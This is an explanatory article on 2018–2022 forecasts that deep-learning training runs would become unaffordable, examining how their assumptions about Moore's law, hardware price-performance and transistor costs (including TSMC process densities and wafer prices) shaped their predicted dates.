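# The assumed end of Moore's law in forecasts that deep learning would become unaffordable

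## Why the price of computing matters to forecasts of AI progress

Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI systems, trains neural networks. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and training consists of repeatedly passing examples through the network and correcting the numbers a little each time. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition. Anyone who knows the size of the network and the quantity of data can calculate the number of operations, then use a chip's speed and price to work out what the training will cost.

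Between 2018 and 2022, several analysts extrapolated the growing cost of training deep learning models. They concluded that within a few years the largest training runs would cost more than any company could pay, and soon afterwards more than a government could. Their forecasts depended on how fast the runs were growing and how fast hardware would improve. Computing had become steadily cheaper for half a century, a trend popularly known as Moore's law, but by 2018 prominent computer architects regarded that era as over. If chips no longer improved fast enough, larger runs would have to cost more.

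### Counting the work

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. Because the totals are so large, researchers often count in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day, which is 10^15 × 86,400, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a standard laptop would need about a year to do this much work. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

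Laboratories train neural networks on accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for matrix arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Manufacturers advertise a peak rate for each chip, but a training run achieves only a share of it, called the utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The peak rate also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The same chip does 16-bit arithmetic faster than 32-bit arithmetic. A figure for operations per dollar therefore means little unless it comes with the format, the utilisation and whether the price is for buying the chip or renting it.

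### What "Moore's law" refers to

Moore's law comes from *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which Gordon Moore wrote while he was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. He tracked the "complexity for minimum component costs", the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, rather than just the number that engineers could fit. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also makes a fatal defect more likely. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. Moore saw that number doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost of each component to fall to a tenth within five years. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which became the commonly used version.

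Count and cost thus began as one statement, and later usage pulled them apart. Chris Mack, a specialist in lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon), argued in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* in 2015 that the law "is not one simple concept" and that its meaning had shifted repeatedly. Forecasts about AI use the name for at least three different quantities:

- **Transistors per chip.** This is the strict sense, a count that doubles about every two years.
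- **Cost per transistor.** By Mack's figures it fell over fifty years from $30 in 2015 money to about a billionth of a dollar.
- **Computation per dollar**, or price-performance. This is the loose sense, in which computers keep getting cheaper for the work they do.

Even careful writers switch between transistor counts, chip performance and price when they describe Moore's law. Lohn and Musser, for example, describe it as a doubling of the computational power of a single microchip. Wikipedia's article *Moore's law* traces the often-repeated doubling time of 18 months to the Intel executive David House, who was also talking about chip performance.

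The cost of training a model depends directly on how much computation a dollar buys, not on how many transistors a chip has. A chip with twice the transistors that does twice the work at twice the price does not change that cost. Designers can lower it without adding transistors by rearranging them to suit neural networks. Evidence that transistor counts are growing more slowly is therefore not evidence about the price of computing without a further argument connecting the two.

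### The end of Dennard scaling

For about three decades, all three quantities moved together because of Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to frequency × capacitance × voltage squared. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former length. Twice as many then fit in the same area. Each transistor's capacitance falls to 0.7, its voltage can fall to 0.7 as well, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power becomes 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7², or roughly half. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore gives off about the same heat as before and can do up to 2.8 times the work. Manufacturers kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon about the same, according to Mack, so most of that gain reached the buyer.

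This arrangement ended because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Once transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres, they leaked current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse. With voltage fixed, the same shrink multiplies each transistor's power by 1.4 × 0.7 × 1, or about 1, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per unit of area. Even if the clock speed stays the same, it gives off 1.4 times as much. Accounts differ on the date. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the trouble in the mid-2000s. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) describes a marked slowdown from 2007, with almost nothing left by 2012.

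More transistors no longer brought proportionally more computation. Chip designers turned to putting several processor cores on one chip, which helps only when a program can divide its work. Turing Award winners Hennessy and Patterson give the example of a program that spends 1% of its time on steps that must run one after another. Using 64 cores speeds it up only about 35 times, while all 64 draw power. This is why the price-performance of general-purpose computing stopped rising in proportion to the transistor count.

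Cost per transistor has a separate history that the end of Dennard scaling does not explain. Transistors kept getting cheaper for about ten years after the voltage problem appeared. Mack reports that over that decade manufacturing cost per unit of silicon area rose about 10% a year while the area of a transistor shrank about 25% a year, so the cost of each transistor fell about 17% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). More expensive lithography threatened this decline. A new generation of printing machines was more than ten years late, and chipmakers were patterning their finest layers in two passes instead of one. Mack thought that 2015 might be the year transistors stopped getting cheaper. Hennessy (2020) likewise lists two changes in his lecture slides: power became the main constraint, and transistors began to cost money even when unused.

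Transistor counts had also fallen behind. Hennessy and Patterson found a roughly 15-fold gap by 2018 between Moore's 1975 projection and what manufacturers achieved. They measured that gap on Intel microprocessors, however, and Mack had observed three years earlier that manufacturers were still competing to fit as many transistors as possible on the highest-end graphics processors, the kind of chip that trains neural networks. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, published by O'Reilly, Patterson noted that microprocessor performance had improved by only 3% in the previous year while machine-learning researchers wanted ten times more computation each year, but he predicted that specialised chips would improve faster than Moore's original law.

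### The cost of a run

One identity connects these quantities to a budget:

cost of a run = training compute ÷ computation bought per dollar

Lohn and Musser estimated that one petaflop/s-day on Google's TPU v3 cost about $450 at the cloud rental price, or 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in the chip's 16-bit format. At that rate, training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million. This calculation assumes that the chips ran at full advertised speed throughout, and Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth.

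For forecasting, the same identity matters more as a statement about growth:

cost growth = compute growth ÷ price-performance growth

Growth rates here are yearly factors, so 10 means ten times as much each year. If the largest training run uses 10^23 FLOP and a dollar rents 2 × 10^17 FLOP, the run costs $500,000. A year later, the largest run needs ten times the compute, and a dollar rents 1.25 times as much. The new run uses 10^24 FLOP at 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and costs $4 million, which is eight times as much (10 ÷ 1.25). The table continues the example for five years and compares it with two other assumptions about hardware.

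| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost if price-performance stands still | Cost if it grows 1.25 times a year | Cost if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^23 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 1 | 10^24 | $5 million | $4 million | $3.5 million |
| 3 | 10^26 | $500 million | $256 million | $177 million |
| 5 | 10^28 | $50 billion | $16 billion | $9 billion |

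If hardware improves at the full pace of Moore's law over five years, the final bill falls by a factor of nearly six. When compute grows tenfold a year, that saving offsets only about nine months of growth, so deep learning that would have become unaffordable at the end of year five becomes unaffordable in the autumn of year six. At such rates of growth, the date depends far more on how quickly the amount of compute grows than on how quickly chips improve.

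Recent data fit the identity reasonably well. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that training costs grow about 3.4 times a year, and Epoch's own figure is 3.5.

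### The 2018 trend and the expected wall

Most forecasters took their numerator, the growth in training compute, from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a short analysis of well-known results. It begins with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, which trained for five to six days on two consumer GPUs. Assuming a utilisation of one third, OpenAI estimated that this took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and a direct count of the network's operations gave 0.0054. The analysis ends with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, for which *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) uses a figure of about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. A line fitted through the results between them doubles every 3.4 months.

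The computing used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, so it grew by a factor of about 11.5 a year (2^(12/3.4)), which OpenAI rounded to ten. Doubling every two years would have meant a factor of 1.41 a year and a sevenfold increase over the whole period, rather than a 300,000-fold one.

These numbers are rough estimates. OpenAI chose prominent results that used a lot of compute and had enough published detail, and it aimed to estimate the compute for each only to within a factor of two or three. It also counted all operations equally, regardless of number format, so a switch to faster, less precise arithmetic appears in the trend as growth in compute. These limitations don't change the main finding, because a threefold error is small compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

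OpenAI later added results going back to 1959 and found that until 2012 training compute had doubled about every two years. This is what one would expect if researchers spent about the same on their largest experiments from decade to decade while computers became cheaper. OpenAI attributed the faster growth after 2012 partly to better chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Large results from 2012 to 2014 typically used one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations a second. In the next two years they used 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion. Each chip had become about five times faster, and the number of chips had grown by ten times or more.

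Better chips provide more compute for the same money, but any growth beyond that requires buying more chips, which is why compute growth was forecast to become unaffordable. If price-performance doubles every two years, compute growth of 11.5 times a year means cost growth of 11.5 ÷ 1.41, or about 8 times a year. If price-performance improves more slowly, costs grow faster. Carey, writing two months after OpenAI, assumed that prices were falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years and estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years (dividing compute growth by price-performance growth gives 1.05 to 1.3 years from the same inputs).

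OpenAI did not predict an early stop. It accepted that cost would eventually limit the use of ever more chips, but it estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, against a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and judged that "absolute limits remain far away". That was true in dollars, but the trend would reach those limits within years. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion is a 200,000-fold increase, which takes a little under six years at eightfold annual growth. The starting figure is arguably too high, since a laboratory uses its machines for many runs, but even a figure ten times lower would add only about a year.

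A forecaster in 2018 therefore had good grounds for saying that something would have to change, but the arithmetic does not show what. Runs could grow more slowly than the trend, perhaps because better algorithms reached the same results with fewer operations. A dollar could buy more computation than the record of ordinary processors suggested. Or companies could be willing to pay bills that looked absurd at the time. As late as November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If deep learning did not become unaffordable in the way the forecasts described, the remaining question is which term of the identity they got wrong, and by how much.

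## What three forecasts assumed about hardware

Three of the forecasts from 2018 to 2022 give enough detail for a reader to redo the arithmetic. In July 2018, Carey asked how long the largest experiments could keep growing before no company or government could pay for one. In 2020, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues worked out in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* what it would cost to reach particular scores on standard tests of image recognition and language. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser calculated when a single run would cost as much as the United States produces in a year. All three forecasts expected cost to become a problem soon, but their assumptions about hardware ranged from constant prices to prices falling faster than Moore's law would suggest.

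### Carey's falling prices

Carey needed to know what the largest experiment cost in 2018, how fast that cost was rising and how much anyone would ever pay. He took AlphaGo Zero as the largest experiment and put its cost at $10 million, the point where two estimates met. The first used a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the hardware behind the program cost as much as $35 million. Other projects used the same machines, so Carey attributed $10 million to $30 million to AlphaGo Zero. The second used the $6.50 an hour that Google charged the public for a TPU. At that price the final training run would have cost $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of the public price, which gives around $3 million for the final run and up to $10 million for the whole experiment.

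He based his spending ceilings on what large organisations already spent. Amazon's research and development budget was $22.6 billion and Google's $16.6 billion, so he assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. He set the ceiling for a government at 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion. The Manhattan Project had used about that share of GDP at its peak, and NASA about half that share during the Apollo programme.

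Carey took his hardware assumption from AI Impacts, the forecasting project that published his essay. Over the previous quarter-century, the computation a dollar bought had grown tenfold every four years, but prices up to early 2017 suggested that the same gain now took about twelve years. The recent figures are for buying hardware and for 32-bit arithmetic. These rates give a range of growth factors from 1.21 to 1.78 a year. Moore's law in the loose sense, at 1.41, is well inside that range, so Carey's conclusion did not depend on Moore's law ending.

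To combine the growth in compute with the fall in prices, it is easiest to count in factors of ten. Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, at which compute grows tenfold every 0.969 years. That is 1.032 factors of ten a year. Cheaper hardware takes back 1/12 of a factor of ten a year in the slow case and 1/4 in the fast case, and the remainder is the growth in cost:

- Slow fall in prices: 1.032 − 0.083 = 0.949 factors of ten a year, so cost rises tenfold every 1.05 years.
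- Fast fall in prices: 1.032 − 0.250 = 0.782 factors of ten a year, so cost rises tenfold every 1.28 years.

Carey's third footnote gives 1.13 and 1.39 years instead. He subtracted the yearly fall in prices from 0.969, the number of years that compute takes to grow tenfold, when he should have subtracted it from 1.032, the number of factors of ten in a year. The mistake is easy to miss because both numbers are close to 1. In his slow case, he has the largest experiment costing $20 billion after 3.7 years. By his own inputs, compute would have grown about 7,000-fold by then and its price would have roughly halved, so the experiment would cost about $34 billion.

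| | Carey's figures | With the algebra corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Time for cost to rise tenfold | 1.13 to 1.39 years | 1.05 to 1.28 years |
| Time until an experiment costs $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| Time until an experiment costs $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| Extra time if hardware becomes 1,000 times cheaper | 3.4 to 4.2 years | 3.2 to 3.8 years |

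The correction makes each date a few months earlier, but the argument still holds. Carey summarised his results as a limit of 3.5 to 10 years. The lower figure is for a company facing slowly falling prices, and the upper figure is for a government with rapidly falling prices and a new kind of specialised hardware that makes computation a further thousand times cheaper.

In that last case, Carey put the hardware assumption to a severe test. He added a thousandfold improvement, equal to ten doublings or twenty years of Moore's law, to the ordinary fall in prices. This extended the trend by only three to four years, because the trend used up a factor of ten in about a year.

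Cheaper hardware moves the date when the money runs out by only a few years, but it makes much more difference to how much compute the money has bought by then. Carey estimated this amount too, to compare the trend with estimates of the computation in a human brain. By his figures, the largest experiment at the limit would use between 1.3 × 10^7 and 5.6 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. With the algebra corrected, the range is about 7 × 10^6 to 8 × 10^12. At the upper end, cheaper hardware contributes more of the growth than the larger budget does, because a government spends 20,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero cost, while each dollar buys more than 200,000 times as much computation.

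Carey described his dates as upper bounds, since the trend might stop earlier if AI research proved less useful than people hoped. He thought the trend could last much beyond a decade only if economic output grew tenfold or more each year, presumably because of some extremely powerful AI.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman had just given a House committee a different forecast, which Carey quotes in a footnote. Brockman expected the trend to continue for another five years "using only today's proven hardware technologies", without quantum or optical computers. Carey called this a bold prediction. Under Carey's model, private organisations would have dropped out before the five years were over, and a government could have kept up for at most one more year.

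Carey's inputs can also be used to estimate the cost of Brockman's forecast. Five more years of growth at the same pace would multiply compute by about 145,000. Starting from $10 million, the largest experiment would then cost about $550 billion if price-performance improved tenfold every twelve years, or about $80 billion if it improved tenfold every four. Keeping the cost under $20 billion would have required price-performance to improve by a factor of about 2.35 every year. Both forecasts could be right if enough chips existed but nobody bought them, since Brockman was talking about what the hardware could do and Carey about who would pay for it.

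### Thompson and colleagues' constant price

Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 research papers in image classification, object detection, question answering, named-entity recognition (finding the names of people and places in a text) and machine translation, and estimated how much more computation each improvement in accuracy had taken. They then used these estimates, rather than a trend line through the largest experiments, to project how much computation it would take to beat the best scores so far. The figures here come from the first version of their paper, which they posted in July 2020.

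According to Thompson and colleagues, neural networks for decades grew no faster than computation per dollar, so the cost of running them stayed roughly stable. Moving the work to GPUs brought a one-off gain, 5- to 15-fold at first and more than 35-fold by 2012. The networks' use of computation then grew tenfold a year, a rate that would use up a 35-fold gain in about eighteen months. They thought hardware was adding little else beyond "the meager improvements from the last vestiges of Moore's Law" and attributed much of the growth to running more machines for longer. NoisyStudent, a leading image classifier of 2019, trained for about as long as AlexNet, but on about 1,000 TPUs instead of two GPUs.

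Thompson and colleagues concluded from this reliance on more machines that costs would rise at roughly the same rate as compute. In the identity, this sets the growth factor for price-performance to about 1, where 1 means no growth. They expected specialised chips to make little difference, because they argued that trading generality for efficiency brings diminishing returns. They listed analog, neuromorphic (brain-inspired), optical and quantum computers as possible successors, none of which had yet displaced existing chips.

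The projections convert computation into money "on current hardware", using conversion factors from a 2019 study of the energy used by language models. The clearest example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs must sort into 1,000 classes. The best program at the time ranked a wrong label first for 11.5% of the test images, and Thompson and colleagues chose an error rate of 5% as their first target.

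The computation for that target comes from a curve they fitted to past results. They measured performance as one divided by the error rate and found that the computation needed rose as a power of performance. When they estimated computation from the number of processors, each processor's rated 32-bit speed and the training time, the exponent was about 14. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% improves performance by a factor of 2.3, and 2.3^14 is about 116,000, which agrees with the 10^5-fold increase they report.

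| ImageNet error rate | Training compute | Cost | Implied price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the best in 2020) | 10^23 FLOP | $1 million | 10^17 FLOP per dollar |
| 5% | 10^28 FLOP | $100 billion | 10^17 FLOP per dollar |
| 1% | 10^37 FLOP | $10^20 | 10^17 FLOP per dollar |

The paper does not state the price in the last column, but its figures for computation and cost imply it. For the 5% target, the published table lists 10^19 gigaflops, or 10^28 FLOP, at a cost of $10^11, which works out to 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The result is the same for all five tests in the table, for both near and distant targets. The table gives only whole powers of ten, so the true price could be several times higher or lower, but the result is close to the 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar that Lohn and Musser later derived from the rental price of a TPU.

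The figure was a reasonable price for 2020, but the paper made a strong assumption by applying it to runs that nobody would attempt for years. It doesn't test what happens if hardware gets cheaper in the meantime, and its alternative scenarios change only the amount of computation. In one, the computation needed grows exponentially with performance, which fitted the data about as well, and the 5% target takes 10^36 FLOP and costs $10^19.

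Hardware alone would have to improve 100,000-fold to bring the cost of the 5% target from $100 billion back down to $1 million. That would take about 33 years at the pace of Moore's law, and 20 or 60 years at the two ends of Carey's range. But $100 billion is only half of what Carey thought a government could spend on one experiment. It is five times his limit for a company, and Moore's law would close that gap in less than five years. The 1% target would remain unaffordable under any plausible hardware assumption, because it costs about five million times the US GDP that Carey used.

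Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They called the costs "prohibitive" and used the projections to show how much improvement researchers would need. That improvement could come from more efficient hardware or better algorithms, as long as the combined gain was large enough. In a robustness check, they estimated that three years of algorithmic progress had been equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, better algorithms alone would provide the missing factor of 100,000 in fifteen years, but Thompson and colleagues doubted that the estimate held for the most advanced systems.

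The forecast is therefore conditional. If deep learning continues as before, it will not reach these scores at an acceptable cost, so something has to change. The condition is easy to lose in a summary. Thompson and colleagues kept the statement that they did not anticipate such runs in a September 2020 research brief for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. But the brief's opening points include the claim that progress was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable", and its conclusion refers to an era of slowing hardware improvements.

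Thompson and colleagues released a revised version of the paper in 2022, for which they examined 1,527 papers. Their main estimate for ImageNet had been a power of 9, which they got by counting the operations in each network. They replaced it with a power of 12.5. Halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much computation under the new estimate, compared with about 500 times under the old one. The revised version kept the phrase about the last vestiges of Moore's law.

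### Lohn and Musser's race with GDP

Lohn and Musser started from a rental price because it already covers buildings, cooling and maintenance staff. A TPU v3 rented for just under $8 an hour and could perform about 420 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one petaflop/s-day takes about 57 hours, which gives their figure of $450. They estimated that utilisation in practice reaches at most 30% to 50%, but assumed full utilisation to avoid exaggerating the cost.

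They then applied this price to OpenAI's trend rather than to any particular model. By the end of 2021 the trend called for a run of just over a million petaflop/s-days, which would have cost more than $450 million. At a constant price, the bill then passes a series of well-known public projects:

| What the largest run would cost as much as | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
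| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The entire US economy for a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser had reasons for starting with a constant price. The lowest price per gigaflop on record had not fallen since 2017, and the rents that Amazon and Google charged for GPUs had barely moved. (One item of evidence, a comparison of two Nvidia chips, was for 32-bit arithmetic, while the $450 was a 16-bit price.) The longer record looked better. Computation per dollar had doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s, though only every three to five years in the most recent decade. They considered much of this data outdated or of doubtful quality, so they tested several rates:

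| Computation per dollar | When the largest run costs as much as US GDP |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 |
| Doubles every year | By the end of the decade |

Even the full pace of Moore's law delays the crossing by only eleven months. OpenAI's trend amounts to 3.53 doublings a year and Moore's law to half a doubling. Cheaper hardware therefore cancels about 14% of the exponent, and the cost still doubles about three times a year. The general formula is:

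years until the limit = doublings needed ÷ (yearly doublings of compute − yearly doublings of price-performance)

At the beginning of 2021, the cost implied by the trend had to double about 19.3 times to reach the GDP expected for 2026. If the price of computation stays constant, the cost doubles 3.53 times a year and reaches that GDP in 19.3 ÷ 3.53, or about 5.5 years. If computation per dollar doubles every four years, the cost doubles 3.28 times a year and takes 5.9 years. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, the cost doubles 3.03 times a year and takes 6.4 years. These results match the published dates to within about a month. By the same method, if computation per dollar doubled every year, the cost would reach that GDP in the second half of 2028.

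Other inputs change the date about as much as hardware does. If chips run at 30% to 50% of their top speed, a run costs two to three times as much, and every date in the tables is three to six months earlier. The starting point matters more. On the day OpenAI released GPT-3, the trend was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 had used 3,640. Nvidia's engineers estimated in 2021 that a language model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days. Lohn and Musser calculated that such a model would have been a year behind the trend if it had appeared in October 2021. Six years of Moore's law would delay the date by slightly less than that.

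They concluded that the slowdown might already have begun, and they expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest. Their reasons were cost, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many chips work together. They did not claim that large models were about to become unaffordable. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would cost about $200 million, and one with 100 trillion parameters over $2 billion, a sum they considered well within a state's means. But they thought no one could afford another four or five years of growth at 11.5 times a year.

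### The same hardware in all three forecasts

Applying the same rates of improvement to each forecast shows how much each one depends on hardware. This requires a date for each forecast, and the paper by Thompson and colleagues gives none. Gabriel Manso, one of its four authors, later gave one in a talk that the Computing Community Consortium (2024) summarised. He said the ImageNet error rate should reach 5% in 2026 and 3% in 2029 if scores continued along their trend since 2012. The middle column of the table gives the cost of reaching 5% in 2026, after six years of cheaper hardware. The other two columns use the corrected formula for Carey and the method above for Lohn and Musser.

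| Growth in computation per dollar | Carey: an experiment costs $20 billion | Thompson and colleagues: cost of 5% error on ImageNet in 2026 | Lohn and Musser: a run costs as much as US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | September 2021 | $100 billion | June 2026 |
| Tenfold in 12 years (1.21 times a year) | January 2022 | $32 billion | December 2026 |
| Doubling every two years (1.41 times a year) | April 2022 | $12.5 billion | May 2027 |
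| Tenfold in 4 years (1.78 times a year) | September 2022 | $3.2 billion | March 2028 |

Varying the hardware assumptions across their full range moves the date in Carey's forecast by one year, and in Lohn and Musser's by less than two. The dates move so little because both forecasts calculate when a rapidly growing bill will reach a fixed or slowly growing limit. Someone who expected Moore's law to continue would have had to accept nearly the same dates as someone who thought it had ended.

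Thompson and colleagues fixed the amount of computation instead, so any hardware improvement lowers the cost proportionally. Over six years, improvement at the fast end of Carey's range would cut the cost of the 5% target by a factor of about 30 compared with no improvement, from a sum that only a government could consider to one well below Carey's limit for a company. Their assumption of constant prices therefore affects their forecast far more than the equivalent assumption affects the other two, and they are the only ones who did not test it. Even so, the two curves they fitted give estimates of the computation needed for that target that differ by a factor of 10^8, far more than any of these rates of hardware improvement could offset.

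Cheaper hardware has little effect on Carey's dates or on Lohn and Musser's, partly because both forecasts assumed that compute would grow very quickly. Both held that growth rate fixed while varying the price of computing. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020, instead of 11.5-fold, a doubling of price-performance every two years offsets about 22% of the exponential growth rate instead of 14%. Slower growth in compute means that training runs take longer to reach any given budget, which gives hardware more time to lower their cost.

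## Smaller transistors and specialised chips: what each contributed

Thompson and colleagues were pessimistic about transistors in 2020, and the record since 2018 largely supports them. But they underestimated how much engineers could still gain from specialised chips that do little except multiply matrices.

### Transistors per square millimetre

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Nvidia's leading data-centre GPUs. It names each generation of its process after a length in nanometres, with N7 arriving in 2018, N5 in 2020, N3 in 2022 and N2 in 2025. These lengths don't match the actual dimensions of the circuits. For example, *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, a 2022 Angstronomics analysis based on electron-microscope images of an Apple phone chip, puts the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates in N5 at 51 nanometres and the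 height of a row of circuits at 210 nanometres.

A formula promoted by Intel turns these two lengths into a density. It uses two standard circuits: a small logic gate with 4 transistors, three gate spacings wide, and a one-bit storage circuit with 32 transistors, nineteen spacings wide. The logic gate has a weight of 60% and the storage circuit 40%. One gate spacing in one row takes up 51 × 210 = 10,710 square nanometres, which gives for N5:

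- Logic gate: 4 ÷ (3 × 10,710 nm²) = 124.5 million transistors per mm²
- Storage circuit: 32 ÷ (19 × 10,710 nm²) = 157.3 million per mm²
- Weighted average: 0.6 × 124.5 + 0.4 × 157.3 = 137.6 million per mm²

By the same method, N7 had 90.6 million transistors per mm², so N5 was 1.52 times as dense. TSMC had claimed 1.8 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech*. TSMC compares the area of a complete processor core in each process, and engineers can lay out the same core to be smaller or faster, so the ratio depends on which layouts TSMC picks. Finished chips agree better with the lower figure. Apple's A14, the first N5 chip, had 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², or 134 million per mm².

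Angstronomics estimated a density of about 215 million transistors per square millimetre for N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TSMC's engineers claimed a further gain of just over 15% for N2 in a 2024 conference paper, whose abstract is on TSMC's *Logic* page. That gain would bring the density to about 247 million, or 2.7 times that of N7 after seven years. Doubling every two years would have produced an elevenfold increase.

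Transistor density doubled about every 4.8 years. TSMC claims a factor of 1.6 for N3E over N5, but even if all of its claims are correct, density rose by a factor of 3.3 (1.8 × 1.6 × 1.15), doubling every four years. In the seven years before N7, it had risen about sixfold, according to figures compiled by the website Live in the Future. Density growth slowed most sharply during the period the forecasts covered.

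These densities are for logic. Processors also contain SRAM, the fast memory that keeps data close to the arithmetic units, and AI chips use a great deal of it. SRAM cells shrank by only 5% between N5 and the first version of N3, and those in N3E are no smaller than N5's, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*. N2 then increased SRAM density by 12%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025). If SRAM and logic each cover half of an N5 chip, moving the design to N3E shrinks the logic by a factor of 1.6 but not the memory, so the chip still needs 81% of its former area.

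The industry's own plans have slipped too. In 2021, a writer on the forum LessWrong argued that transistors could still shrink a lot, based partly on the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the industry's joint forecast. A follow-up, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, found that the roadmap's date for reaching a half-pitch of 8 nanometres had moved from 2028 to 2033. (The half-pitch is half the distance at which the finest pattern on a chip repeats.) The roadmap attributes the delay partly to other ways of saving space, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. The writer was unsure whether progress had levelled off or was taking a different route, but conceded "a stark lack of progress" in density.

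Energy use improved more steadily. TSMC advertised power savings at a given speed of 30% for N5, over 30% for N3E and 30% for N2. Together, these cut a circuit's power to about a third of its N7 level (0.7³ = 0.34). A square millimetre with 2.7 times as many circuits would then give off about as much heat as before. If TSMC's claims hold in practice, shrinking transistors still lowered their power use, but much more slowly than it once did.

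### What a transistor costs

The cost of a transistor is the price of a finished wafer divided by the number of transistors that fit on it. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, with an area of about 70,700 mm². TSMC does not publish its prices, so those below are trade-press estimates. The N7 and N5 figures come from Live in the Future. For 3 nm wafers, TrendForce relays two conflicting reports, one of about $20,000 and another of $25,000 to $27,000. The N2 figure comes from TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025).

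| Process | Logic transistors per mm² | Estimated wafer price | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 (2018) | 91 million | $10,000 | $1.56 |
| N5 (2020) | 138 million | $16,000 | $1.65 |
| N3E (2022–23) | 215 million | $20,000 to $27,000 | $1.32 to $1.78 |
| N2 (2025) | 247 million | $30,000 | $1.72 |

The calculation ignores defects and assumes that logic covers the whole wafer, so true costs are higher, but it shows the trend. Wafer prices tripled while density rose 2.7-fold, so a transistor cost about the same in 2025 as in 2018 in nominal dollars, and a little less after inflation. In Live in the Future's figures, the cost falls to $0.97 per billion transistors at 3 nm, then rises 22% at 2 nm. But for N5 and later processes, those figures use much higher densities than this calculation does, including 171 million transistors per square millimetre for N5, which Angstronomics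 had shown to be wrong.

Sources disagree about when the cost per transistor stopped falling. Milind Shah of Google told the 2023 IEDM, the main conference on transistor technology, that it had been flat since the 28 nm generation of 2011. Zvi Or-Bach, who reported this in Semiconductor Digest, had made the same argument since 2014. He runs a company that develops stacked chips as an alternative to smaller transistors, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The wafer prices above do not quite support a stall at 28 nm. At $3,000 a wafer, 28 nm transistors cost about $2.77 per billion, and the cost then fell by 8% a year until N7, half the rate Mack reported for the decade up to 2015. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* also finds that the cost had been flat for years, and that it is now rising at N2.

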